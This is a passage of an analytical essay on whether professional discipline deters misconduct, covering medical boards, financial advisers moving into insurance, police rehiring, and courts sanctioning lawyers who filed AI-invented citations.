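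Comparing the boards doesn't require knowing m if m is the same in every state. Public Citizen assumes it is, saying there is no reason to believe physicians in one state are more incompetent or dishonest than those in another. On that assumption, the chance of serious action per offense is eleven times higher in Ohio than in Indiana.

Delaware's record supports this reading. The state had the highest rate of serious actions in Harris and Byhoff's study, at 2.71 per 1,000, but ranked 51st of 54 boards in Public Citizen's ranking for 2021–2023, with seven serious actions in three years. The drop probably reflects a change in the board or some unusual years in so small a state, since physicians' conduct is very unlikely to have improved that much in a decade.

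Critics of lenient boards cannot argue that Indiana enforces too little by assuming that its physicians behave as badly as Ohio's, and also claim that more enforcement would improve conduct. Equal conduct would mean that an elevenfold difference in the risk of punishment has had no effect on behavior. If discipline does deter, Ohio's physicians should misbehave less than Indiana's, and the gap in p must be even wider than eleven to one.

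They can partly answer this by saying that the differences are real but physicians don't react to them because they don't know their own state's rate. That may well be true, since few physicians in Indiana are likely to know how often Ohio's board acts. But then a board could also become much stricter without deterring anybody until physicians heard about it. Another reply is that strict boards protect patients through incapacitation, by removing dangerous physicians.

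Comparing physicians' behavior across states would require a measure of misconduct that does not depend on the board, and complaints are the obvious candidate. California received about 62 for every 1,000 physicians in 2024–25, and the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* gives 3,938 new cases for 65,005 licensees of all kinds, or about 61 per 1,000. The similar rates suggest that misconduct may be about equally common in the two states, but complaints also depend on how easy it is to make one, and patients have less reason to complain if they expect their board to do nothing.

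### Why boards take so few licenses

In their defense, the boards mainly argue that they must prove misconduct, that they lack the money to pursue every case, and that they exist to protect patients, which sometimes means retraining a physician.

California's board says it has to close a complaint if there are insufficient grounds to act. Some states make it harder to act by requiring more than the ordinary civil standard of proof, and Oshel and Steinbrook want every state to use the ordinary standard. This would raise the chance of punishment for both guilty and innocent physicians, and a physician who might lose their license even if they follow the rules has less reason to follow them. A modest change in the standard might still help, but deterrence depends on the difference between the risk to the guilty and the risk to the innocent.

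Enforcement is also expensive. California's board spent about $60 million on it in 2024–25, including lawyers and probation monitoring. That is roughly $470,000 for each license revoked or surrendered, although the money also paid for screening thousands of complaints and for milder penalties. In July 2026 the board's own investigators had about 35 cases each.

Georgia's medical board is in a worse position. In *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026), the board said its staffing had not kept pace with its caseload, and it plans to ask for 25 more positions. The state diverts a significant part of physicians' license fees to other purposes. A state audit had recommended letting the board keep its fees, but the article reports that lawmakers largely ignored the audit's recommendations.

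The third defense is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. California had 540 licensees on probation in July 2026. In the preceding three months, 27 probationers completed their terms, 3 surrendered their licenses, and 4 had theirs revoked. If most of the 27 now practice safely, the board has protected their patients without taking away their doctors. But completing probation doesn't prove that a physician practices safely, especially if Oshel and Steinbrook are right that its conditions are hard to enforce.

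Critics think that boards are lenient because physicians run them. In The Hospitalist, Oshel blamed differences between states in an earlier ranking on uneven enforcement, inadequate budgets and boards with too many physicians. Public Citizen wants more members from outside the profession and a culture that puts patients' safety ahead of physicians' livelihoods. Physicians hold 13 of the 15 seats in Georgia and 8 of 15 in California, where the rate of serious actions in 2021–2023 was about three times Georgia's. That difference fits the critics' explanation, but Georgia's board is also short of staff, so comparing these two states cannot show which problem matters more.

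Lack of money does not fully excuse the boards. For $2.50 per physician a year, a board can receive an alert within 24 hours whenever another state's board, a hospital or an insurer reports one of its licensees to the federal database. In 2023, 32 boards had enrolled none of their physicians. Alerts are not enough by themselves, since Massachusetts had enrolled nearly all its physicians and still ranked 38th.

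### Slow and quiet punishment

Delay weakens the threat most for physicians close to retirement. Someone who expects to work for another 30 years and loses the license after three still gives up 27 years of income, while a physician who planned to retire in three years loses little except reputation. About 24% of California's licensees are 65 or older. This may help explain why more than twice as many physicians surrendered their licenses as had them revoked, since surrendering a license is an easy way for a physician near retirement to end a case.

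Medical boards in other states are also slow to act. Fischer (2026), in *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients*, reported on a finding that Arizona's board takes too long to handle complaints. In Washington State, a patient accused an obstetrician of sexual misconduct in January 2022, and three more had complained by the end of 2024. *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026) reports that Washington's board filed charges in April 2025. At least 84 patients have since sued over his care.

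The same board then waited six weeks to announce the charges, while the obstetrician kept seeing patients. State law requires the board to notify the media when it charges a physician. Hiruko (2026), in *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused*, found 12 physicians whose charges the board did not make public until their cases were over. Late publicity weakens general deterrence, but it mainly endangers patients, who cannot avoid a physician because of charges they don't know about. Washington's legislature had already decided against waiting, although there is a fair argument for it, since an accusation can ruin an innocent physician.

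### Lawyers and detection

These rates do not apply directly to lawyers, whose mistakes are often easier to find. A lawyer's court filing goes to a judge and to an opponent with good reason to check it, while a physician's error may sit in a medical record that few people ever read. The tribunal struck Kumar off in the same year he filed his false citations, but his case was unusually quick because disciplinary proceedings were already under way.

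The American Bar Association's model rule sets a higher standard of proof, which makes misconduct harder to establish. But a false citation is unusually easy to prove, because one only has to show that the cited case does not exist.

Lawyers also do a lot of work that no court sees. Years may pass before anyone relies on a contract or letter of advice that contains an invented case, and the client who paid for it is usually the least able to spot the error. For that kind of work, a lawyer's chance of getting caught may be no higher than a physician's.

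## What happens to people after they are disciplined

Medical boards take away few licenses, so most of the physicians they discipline keep practicing. In other professions, people who lose a job or a license can often find another. About half of American financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but many are soon working in the industry again. If the new job is nearly as good, they lose little more than the income they missed in between, so the threat of losing the original job is weak.

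### Repeat offenders

The best data come from finance, because American brokers' disciplinary records are public. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers all American financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory sanction, a dismissal after allegations or a payment to settle a customer's complaint. About a third of those advisers were repeat offenders.

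*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, a summary of this research, reports that past offenders are five times as likely to commit misconduct as comparable advisers in the same firm and place. The median settlement was $40,000, so most of these disputes were not trivial. But some firms probably settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them, and an adviser with difficult customers could have several settlements on record without having done anything wrong.

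The fivefold difference could exist even if discipline works. People with a record were presumably more inclined to misconduct before they were disciplined, and without discipline they might have offended ten times as often as their colleagues. To test specific deterrence, researchers have to estimate how the same people would have behaved if they had not been disciplined.

*Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) comes closer to such a test. It uses civilians' allegations against Chicago police officers and finds strong evidence that an officer commits less misconduct after investigators uphold an allegation. It finds no evidence that this happened because the department moved officers to desk duty or because officers began avoiding police work. These results support specific deterrence more than the research on prison does. But a finding of misconduct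 is far milder than revocation, and officers who keep their jobs still have those jobs to lose.

There is less evidence about physicians. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, Grant and Alfred (2007) found that state medical boards impose very different penalties for similar violations. They recommended rehabilitation for physicians who can improve, and revocation for those who keep incurring penalties. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), which covers 12 years of discipline in Washington State, found common timelines among clinicians who were disciplined again. These timelines might help a board decide when to check on someone it has disciplined.

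Researchers could also use the differences between boards to help test specific deterrence, by comparing how often physicians reoffend after harsh and mild penalties for the same violation. But a strict board may be better at catching repeat offenses, which would make its penalties look less effective than they are. In California, about a third of the licenses physicians lost in the year to June 2024 followed a probation violation, so a milder penalty had already failed to keep those physicians within the rules.

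### Finding another job

Of the advisers who lose their jobs after misconduct, 44% find another in the industry within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. The other half of advisers with new misconduct keep their jobs. If they stay in them, about 72% of all advisers with new misconduct are working in the industry a year later. Those who are rehired tend to move to smaller and less prestigious firms. Egan and colleagues conclude that rehiring partly undoes the discipline that firms impose.

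Discipline may affect senior people even less. Thomson Reuters' *What are the consequences of auditors subject to regulatory enforcement actions* describes research on auditors who faced enforcement, in which partners were less likely than others to leave their positions.

Some firms end up with many offenders partly because honest people leave them. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) found, using data on American advisers from 2004 to 2019, that honest advisers were 14.6% more likely to leave a firm after misconduct there. They prefer firms that tolerate less misconduct, so firms that tolerate more have fewer honest advisers to choose from.

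An offender who moves can also influence new colleagues. *Is Fraud Contagious* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studied mergers between advisory firms, which give advisers coworkers they did not choose. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a history of it. The study compared branches of the same firm, so differences between firms cannot explain the result. Research Live's *Viral actions* reports that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. This suggests that an offender does more damage in an honest office than in one where most people already break the rules. Firms that tolerate misconduct may therefore limit its spread, though their customers remain exposed to it.

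Some fired police officers also find work at other agencies. Grunwald and Rappaport (2020), in *The Wandering Officer*, followed about 98,000 full-time officers at roughly 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. Grunwald said in a Good Authority interview, *What happens when a police officer gets fired* (2020), that in any year about 1,100 officers, or 3% of the state's total, had previously lost a job at another Florida agency. Fired officers who found another police job tended to do so within three years, usually at a smaller agency with fewer resources.

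Police officers who had been fired and then hired by another agency were about twice as likely as other officers to be fired from their next job, and more likely to receive a complaint about their moral character. Grunwald and Rappaport could not determine exactly why agencies had fired them. A new employer may also watch a previously fired officer more closely, which would lead to more firings even if the officer behaved no worse than others. But police officers are hard to fire, so even one dismissal is probably a serious warning sign.

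### Finding another license

Permanently losing one license does not always end a career in finance either, because no single license covers everyone who gives financial advice in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under federal supervision, oversees brokers. The states license insurance sellers, who can also sell annuities, retirement products whose value often depends on the stock market.

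Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, matched the records of 1.2 million brokers with other regulators' records, including those of about 2.3 million insurance sellers. They matched people by name and location because the insurance records used different identification numbers. In a manual check of 150 matches, 2% were wrong.

One study found that 395,887 people stopped working as FINRA brokers over about ten years, and that 34% of them remained registered to give financial advice or sell insurance elsewhere. Earlier research assumed that all these people had left finance, so it overestimated how many careers misconduct ends. About half of the departing brokers with a record of misconduct stayed in finance.

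Of the brokers with a misconduct record who left FINRA, about 49% of the men stayed in finance, compared with 29% of the women. Some women may have preferred to leave, but Honigsberg and colleagues suggest that employers may be less willing to give women a second chance. If so, the same sanction does more damage to a woman's career than to a man's.

Serious misconduct also seems to push brokers toward insurance. The chance that a broker held an insurance license rose from 22% to 34% after serious misconduct, and to 42.5% within five years. The same pattern appeared among brokers at the same firm, in the same county and year.

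In March 2017, for example, FINRA permanently barred a broker after concluding that he had fabricated documents and traded excessively in customers' accounts. He denied this and appealed. Until 2020 his firm's website advertised his long career as a broker without mentioning the ban. In January 2022 he still held an insurance license in North Carolina, although his lawyer said he was not selling insurance.

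Honigsberg and colleagues also calculated each group's chance of new misconduct in a given year:

| Current registration | No serious record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA broker | 0.36% | 2.00% |
| Former broker, now an investment adviser | 0.25% | 2.32% |
| Former broker, now an insurance seller | 0.24% | 2.64% |
| Former broker, now in commodities or futures | 0.56% | 3.47% |

If the annual rate stayed constant at 2%, about a third of these brokers would offend again within 20 years.

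Former brokers with a serious record offended more often than those who stayed registered with FINRA, and the true gap is probably larger than the recorded one, because insurance regulators publish much less about misconduct. But those who left were also more than twice as likely to have two serious reports. They may have been the worst offenders to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that lighter regulation makes people behave worse.

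The rules FINRA proposed in 2018 and 2019 to nudge brokers with bad records out of the industry provide better evidence about cause. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's supervision, but that 98% of them are now registered to sell insurance. This is far above the 34% in the earlier study, which includes people who retired or changed careers for ordinary reasons and is lower partly for that reason.

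Over 90% of the brokers who moved to the insurance side kept licenses to sell annuities, so the move did not limit them to safer work, such as selling simple life insurance. Those who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to commit more of it than their peers.

### Records that follow the offender

A sanction is harder to escape if the next employer, regulator or customer can find out about it. For American physicians, the main record is the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal database that Public Citizen uses for its rankings. Oshel and Steinbrook explain that since 1990 licensing boards, hospitals and professional societies have had to report certain actions against practitioners. Insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a practitioner's behalf.

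Hospitals must check the database before appointing a physician, and at least every two years for existing medical staff. State boards may check it but do not have to. Other health care organizations may check it if they have a formal peer review system. The public can see only anonymous data.

Federal law keeps the reports about named physicians confidential. The usual arguments are that hospitals would report less candidly if patients could read the reports, and that malpractice payments can mislead people because they depend so heavily on a physician's specialty. These are fair reasons to withhold some reports, but much weaker reasons to withhold a board's decision to revoke a license.

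The database omits some misconduct. Hospitals do not have to report a suspension of privileges that lasts 30 days or less, so they can avoid a report by keeping the suspension short. A malpractice settlement that names only the hospital does not appear under the physician's name either.

Even a complete record has no effect if boards ignore it. Wolfe's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* identified 5,887 physicians whom a hospital had reported but no medical board had disciplined.

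Anyone can look up a broker's customer disputes, regulatory actions and past employers on FINRA's BrokerCheck website, which generally covers everyone registered in the past ten years. This lets customers avoid a bad broker even if no regulator acts, but PLANADVISER reports that unsophisticated investors do not know the information exists.

Brokers who move into insurance are hard for the public to track, because the industry has no public national record of individual misconduct. Honigsberg and colleagues found only three states whose standard license search showed insurance sellers' misconduct. Insurance regulators share a national database of complaints and sanctions, but only they and insurance companies can search it.

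An authority that learns from records that someone was disciplined elsewhere must still decide what to do. Reciprocal discipline makes this easier by letting it adopt the first authority's sanction without proving the misconduct again. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer disciplined in one state must promptly inform the disciplinary authorities in any other state where they are licensed. The court there then imposes the same penalty unless there is a good reason not to, such as the lawyer never having had a fair hearing.

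This system depends on the second state finding out, and a lawyer who has just lost a license has little reason to report it. It also normally operates within one profession. A state insurance regulator does not automatically adopt a FINRA ban, and may not even show it to customers. Honigsberg and colleagues describe a case in which Washington State's insurance website did not mention that FINRA had barred a broker. A list of banned users shared among AI companies could similarly work only at the companies that used it.

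### How colleagues respond

Colleagues' behavior is better evidence of general deterrence, because a sanction against one person leaves the others able to commit misconduct. If their misconduct falls afterwards, the reason may be fear of being sanctioned too.

*Physician Health Crime Deterrence* (Chen, Shin and Jena, 2018) studied physicians whose peers were barred from federal health programs such as Medicare. These bans, called exclusions, can follow fraud or patient abuse, and they cut a physician off from a major source of income without taking away the license. The study used a random 20% of Medicare claims to compare physicians who shared patients with an excluded physician to those who did not.

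Billing by the excluded physician's peers rose in the year before the exclusion and fell in the year after, moving back toward that of the comparison group. The response was larger among peers who shared more patients with the excluded physician. It was also larger when the exclusion was harder to predict because no court had required it.

This is consistent with deterrence, but there are other explanations. Billing that has risen unusually high may fall back on its own. Physicians who share patients also refer them to each other, so losing a colleague could reduce their business even if they did not fear punishment.

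A later version of the study, Chen, Shin and Jena's *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes* (2019), deals with some of these problems by looking within organizations and using a statistical model to predict which physicians were likely to be committing fraud. After a colleague's indictment, these physicians saw fewer patients, billed less for each patient and charged less per service. Lost referrals could explain the drop in patients but do not easily explain the lower charges per service.

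The physicians began responding at the indictment, before the exclusion took effect, so they may have feared prosecution more than losing access to Medicare. A fall in billing may also overstate the fall in fraud, because frightened physicians may stop providing some legitimate care.

Direct evidence on revocation comes from research on auditors. Accounting firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before they can audit companies listed in the United States, and the board can revoke that registration. *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement* (2023) examined the first revocation in each local market and found that it deterred other audit firms. The effect was stronger when the case received more news coverage and when the other firms were closer to the sanctioned firm or had similar clients. This pattern is good evidence of deterrence,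 because publicity should matter much less if something else caused the improvement.

The type of sanction may affect who responds. *The Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Sanctions*, a doctoral thesis on the four largest audit firms, links sanctions against partners to stronger responses in the partners' own offices. Sanctions against an office led to broader improvements at the firm's other offices.

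Professionals can also change their behavior without anyone losing a license. *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* (Howard and McCarthy, 2021) studied a federal investigation into hospitals that had implanted heart defibrillators in patients who did not need them. It estimates that the investigation reduced unnecessary implants in Florida by 22%. It also estimates national savings of $2.7 billion over ten years, nearly ten times the $280 million the government recovered in settlements. This fits Nagin's view that the chance of getting caught matters most, although the settlements were also large enough to worry a hospital.

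Fear of discipline can also deter good work. *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, an interview study of opioid prescribers in West Virginia, describes physicians who changed how they prescribed after the authorities investigated their colleagues. The physicians heard about these cases from patients, other physicians, local news and the medical board's announcements. Their caution probably prevented some addiction, but it may also have left patients in pain. Similarly, a lawyer who reads about a colleague's AI-invented citations could start checking every case they cite, or give up a useful tool.

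### Deterred, stopped or relocated

Removing offenders prevents less misconduct if they carry on elsewhere. Let s be the share who continue in similar work, and k the harm each of them does there compared with before. The share of their misconduct that removal prevents is then:

Share prevented = 1 − s × k

If 98% of removed brokers sell insurance and do as much harm as before, removing them prevents only 2% of the harm. If selling insurance instead halves the harm each of them does, removal prevents 51%. Nobody has measured how much the harm changes, and some of these brokers may sell very little insurance, so the true figure could be higher than 51%. But FINRA cannot assume that every broker who leaves its supervision stops doing harm.

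Revocation stops physicians from continuing similar work much more reliably than it stops brokers. *Out of Bounds*, an article on discipline for opioid prescribing, notes that practicing medicine after revocation is a crime in every American state. Even milder discipline can cost a physician hospital privileges, malpractice insurance or the right to bill public programs. A physician licensed in several states may still be able to practice in another one, but a physician who has lost every license cannot legally do similar work under a different job title, the way a broker can by selling annuities.

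The brokers who left FINRA took the threat of punishment seriously, since thousands of them reacted to rules that were only proposals, but they found a way to avoid it. If insurance regulators had refused to license them, some would probably have left finance, and others might have decided to follow the rules.

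## Lawyers punished for citations invented by AI

Lawyers are the largest group of licensed professionals punished for misusing generative AI. Nearly all of them gave a court citations or quotations that a model had invented. Since 2023, cases have multiplied and sanctions have become harsher, and some judges have concluded that the milder punishments failed to deter lawyers. The rise in cases alone does not prove this, because more people now use AI for legal work and courts look harder for its mistakes.

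### From one case to more than 2,000

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

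Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had assumed the story would "inoculate" other lawyers, but later called that assumption naive. By May 2025, Charlotin's new database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations, the usual name for content that a model invents, were really a problem in court. His worldwide total has grown twentyfold since that May:

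| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the latest figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that there are not many cases, "all things considered".

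Charlotin lists a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. As an exception, he also lists some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The total includes decisions in which the judge only issued a warning, so it is not a count of punishments. It also omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on October 12, 2026. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the decisions involving lawyers, courts issued 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. At that pace, the 2026 total would be more than twice the 2025 total.

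The pace of new cases may be slowing. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Some of this decline could disappear as Charlotin adds past decisions to the database. It held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, but subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total now leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has evidently found more than 200 older decisions since December. If the third quarter's count also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the first quarter has now.

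It is also unclear how much the models have improved. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, cites research in which invented citations did not consistently become rarer over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, which dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the models lawyers were using in late 2026.

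The errors may also have become harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A nonexistent case is easy to spot, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument.

### What courts do to the lawyers they catch

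Most courts take no action against the lawyer's license. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as including a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money above $1. At least 313, more than half, had neither. Some of those ended in a warning, and others are orders to explain the citations, which may have led to a sanction later.

Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* describes 19 American matters in which a court took formal action against a lawyer. It leaves out most of the mild outcomes, so it is useful for seeing what the serious ones look like. Sorted by the heaviest consequence for any lawyer involved, they come out as follows:

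| Heaviest consequence | Matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension, or a ban from appearing in a court | 3 | *Crabill*, *Lnu*, *Withers* |
| Removal from the case | 3 | *Johnson*, *Farris*, *Wadsworth* |
| Referral for possible discipline | 4 | *Park*, *Noland*, *Whiting*, *Prososki* |
| Public reprimand or admonishment | 2 | *Fivehouse*, *Nwaubani* |
| Mainly money | 7 | *Mata*, *Fletcher*, *Couvrette* |

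The largest sum is the $110,204 that two lawyers owed in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. Most of it was the other side's legal fees. The court set the penalty itself at $15,500, charging $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations.

The usual fine is much smaller; the median sum in Vaquill's count was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. As a hypothetical example, if checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, skipping the check gains $600. A $3,000 fine outweighs that gain only if the chance of paying it is above 20%. The lawyer is fined only if the brief contains an invented citation, somebody notices it, and the judge chooses to impose a fine. Few lawyers would put the chance of all three above 20%.

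Lawyers can lose more than the fine. A published order links their names to the fake cases in a public record that clients and other judges can find, and they could eventually lose their licenses after a referral to a disciplinary body. That body follows its own procedure, and many of the referrals made in 2025 and 2026 have probably not produced a result yet, so lawyers may still be underestimating what could happen to them.

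### Lying about the error

The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) is the fullest account of how a bad brief can lead to a suspension. Mike Singh Sethi's California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its legal arguments, and no lawyer read the cases they cited. Sethi signed one brief that cited two nonexistent cases, which the government's lawyers did not flag in their answering brief.

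A colleague, William Rounds, found the errors while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by replacing the citations with real cases that had similar names, but those cases did not support the argument either. When the judges asked Rounds about AI at the hearing, he denied three times that anyone had used it, then conceded minutes later that somebody might have.

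The judges also found nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's other briefs. They fined both lawyers $2,500, suspended them from practicing before the Ninth Circuit for six months and required certificates about AI use in their filings for two years. They wrote that the discipline was severe because of a "repeated failure of candor", and that an early admission and apology might have earned a lighter penalty. The clients still won their appeal.

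Within a month of the Ninth Circuit's ban, the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended Sethi from the immigration courts too, after government lawyers asked for reciprocal discipline. Without this second suspension, a ban from one appeals court might have had little effect on his immigration practice. In the final decision, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) rejected Sethi's arguments that he had improved his procedures and that his clients would suffer. The board suspended him for six months, the same length as the Ninth Circuit's suspension and with the same start date.

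Other suspensions also involved dishonesty. Mach (2026) reports in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* that a lawyer who lied about using ChatGPT received what may be the first Canadian suspension based partly on AI use. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill discovered before a hearing that his motion cited fictitious cases, but he said nothing and blamed an intern when the judge raised concerns. He was suspended in 2023 for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

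Ohio's Supreme Court went further on November 24, 2026, when it suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. In Ohio, this is a lighter penalty than disbarment because the lawyer can later apply for reinstatement. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson cited four invented cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge told her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases with different dates or courts, or slightly different names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

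AI misuse was only one reason for Wilson's suspension, and she might well have been suspended without it. The complaint against her covered five client matters, and one couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She had also paid nothing toward the federal court's $7,500 penalty. *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases* (Payne, 2026) lists the aggravating factors, which include a dishonest or selfish motive, a pattern of misconduct and harm to vulnerable victims.

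Judges often say that honesty reduces the penalty. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases of sanctions in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and found that in many of them the judge thought admitting AI use was the simplest way to get a lighter sanction. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* is about a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations.

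Lying doesn't explain every severe penalty, though. The English tribunal struck off Kumar, who was not accused of dishonesty but had repeated his errors after a warning. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal judge in Mississippi banned two lawyers from the district for two years, stressing their blind reliance on technology rather than any dishonesty about it.

Courts also punished some candid lawyers severely. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, the judge issued a supplemental order for the lawyers to explain themselves, and they admitted the same day that they had used ChatGPT. The judge still reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer's briefs contained invented quotations and misstated holdings but no fake cases. The Sixth Circuit credited his prompt and candid response but still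 removed him from the case, denied him his fee for the appeal and reported him for possible discipline.

Other lawyers received light penalties despite being evasive. The *Mata* lawyers filed fabricated copies of nonexistent cases and shared a $5,000 fine. A government lawyer in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* was not candid about using AI but received only a public reprimand, with no fine, because he had already suffered professionally.

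Lying therefore makes a suspension more likely, but so do repetition, other misconduct and a judge who has lost patience. The 19 matters are too few and too selectively chosen to show how much each factor contributes. The judges in *Lnu* and *Fletcher* gave better evidence for the effect of lying when they wrote that they would have considered lighter penalties if the lawyers had not lied, although a judge who wants other lawyers to confess has a reason to emphasize the benefit of honesty.

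If judges reserve suspension mostly for lawyers who lie, the threat of suspension mainly discourages lying. It has a fair chance of working, because a lawyer deciding whether to deny using AI knows what is at stake and has time to think. It gives lawyers less reason to check every citation, since those who promptly admit to a fake one can expect a modest fine. In *Doiban*, another Oregon case, for example, the usual formula would have produced a penalty of at least $16,500, but the court reduced it to $10,000, partly because it accepted the lawyer's explanation and his firm had adopted new procedures.

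This leniency weakens the incentive to check citations, but without it lawyers would have less reason to admit a mistake quickly, and a court might then rely on the fake case in a judgment. A court that wants both careful checking and quick admissions could follow the *Farris* approach, rewarding honesty while keeping the penalty high enough to deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs.

### Which lawyers get caught

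Most of the lawyers work alone or in small firms. *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

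Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the profession, so the 90% figure doesn't prove that lawyers in those practices offend at a higher rate. A higher rate would not be surprising, because a solo lawyer has no junior colleague to check citations, may be unable to afford a good research service, and must handle the caseload alone. Wilson told her disciplinary hearing that she had struggled to keep up with her clients' work.

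These lawyers do not seem to have weighed the gain against the risk. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn studied, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give inaccurate results. However, claiming ignorance is also the best excuse for a lawyer who knew this and didn't check.

Ignorance has become a less believable excuse with time. The *Mata* lawyers could plausibly claim that they didn't know ChatGPT could invent citations. Sethi and Rounds said that their firm prohibited generative AI, so they presumably knew about the risk, yet they admitted that they did not normally vet the citations in their briefs. They had chosen to save themselves that work, and the fear of suspension could have changed their choice. As fewer lawyers are unaware of the risk, a larger share of offenders should be people whom the threat of punishment can deter.

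A ban on chatbots would not be enough. ChatGPT was the tool courts identified most often, but Vaquill's count also includes 30 to 40 entries naming products sold specifically to lawyers. The Ninth Circuit cited 2024 tests in which such products from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, including answers that misdescribed a real case. The court also pointed out that its rules apply when a lawyer signs and files a document, regardless of who or what wrote it.

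Other professionals rarely appear in these records, because courts usually see the work of accountants or physicians only when they give evidence. About 20 of the American entries involve neither a lawyer nor a person representing themselves, and some of those concern expert witnesses or judges. A court can disregard an expert's report, but it can't threaten the expert with the loss of a law license.

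### Why more cases need not mean that sanctions fail

Several judges have concluded that light sanctions do not deter lawyers from filing invented citations. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* said that reprimands and modest fines had proved insufficient, and the Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting v. City of Athens* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate." *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a paper on detecting legal hallucinations, describes courts imposing harsher sanctions because earlier ones had not worked.

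Judges have good reason to be frustrated, but they see a biased sample. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* and checks every citation never appears before them for citing a fake case. Even if a sanction were very effective, judges would see only the lawyers it failed to deter.

The number of recorded cases, C, depends on at least four things:

C = F × h × (1 − v) × d

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often those drafts contain an invented citation, how often lawyers correct such drafts before filing, and how often a court notices the error and writes about it. Sanctions mostly work by getting lawyers to correct more of these drafts. Suppose that sanctions raise the share corrected from 50% to 75%, which halves the share that reaches the court. If the number of AI-assisted filings triples and courts become twice as likely to record an error, recorded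 cases still triple.

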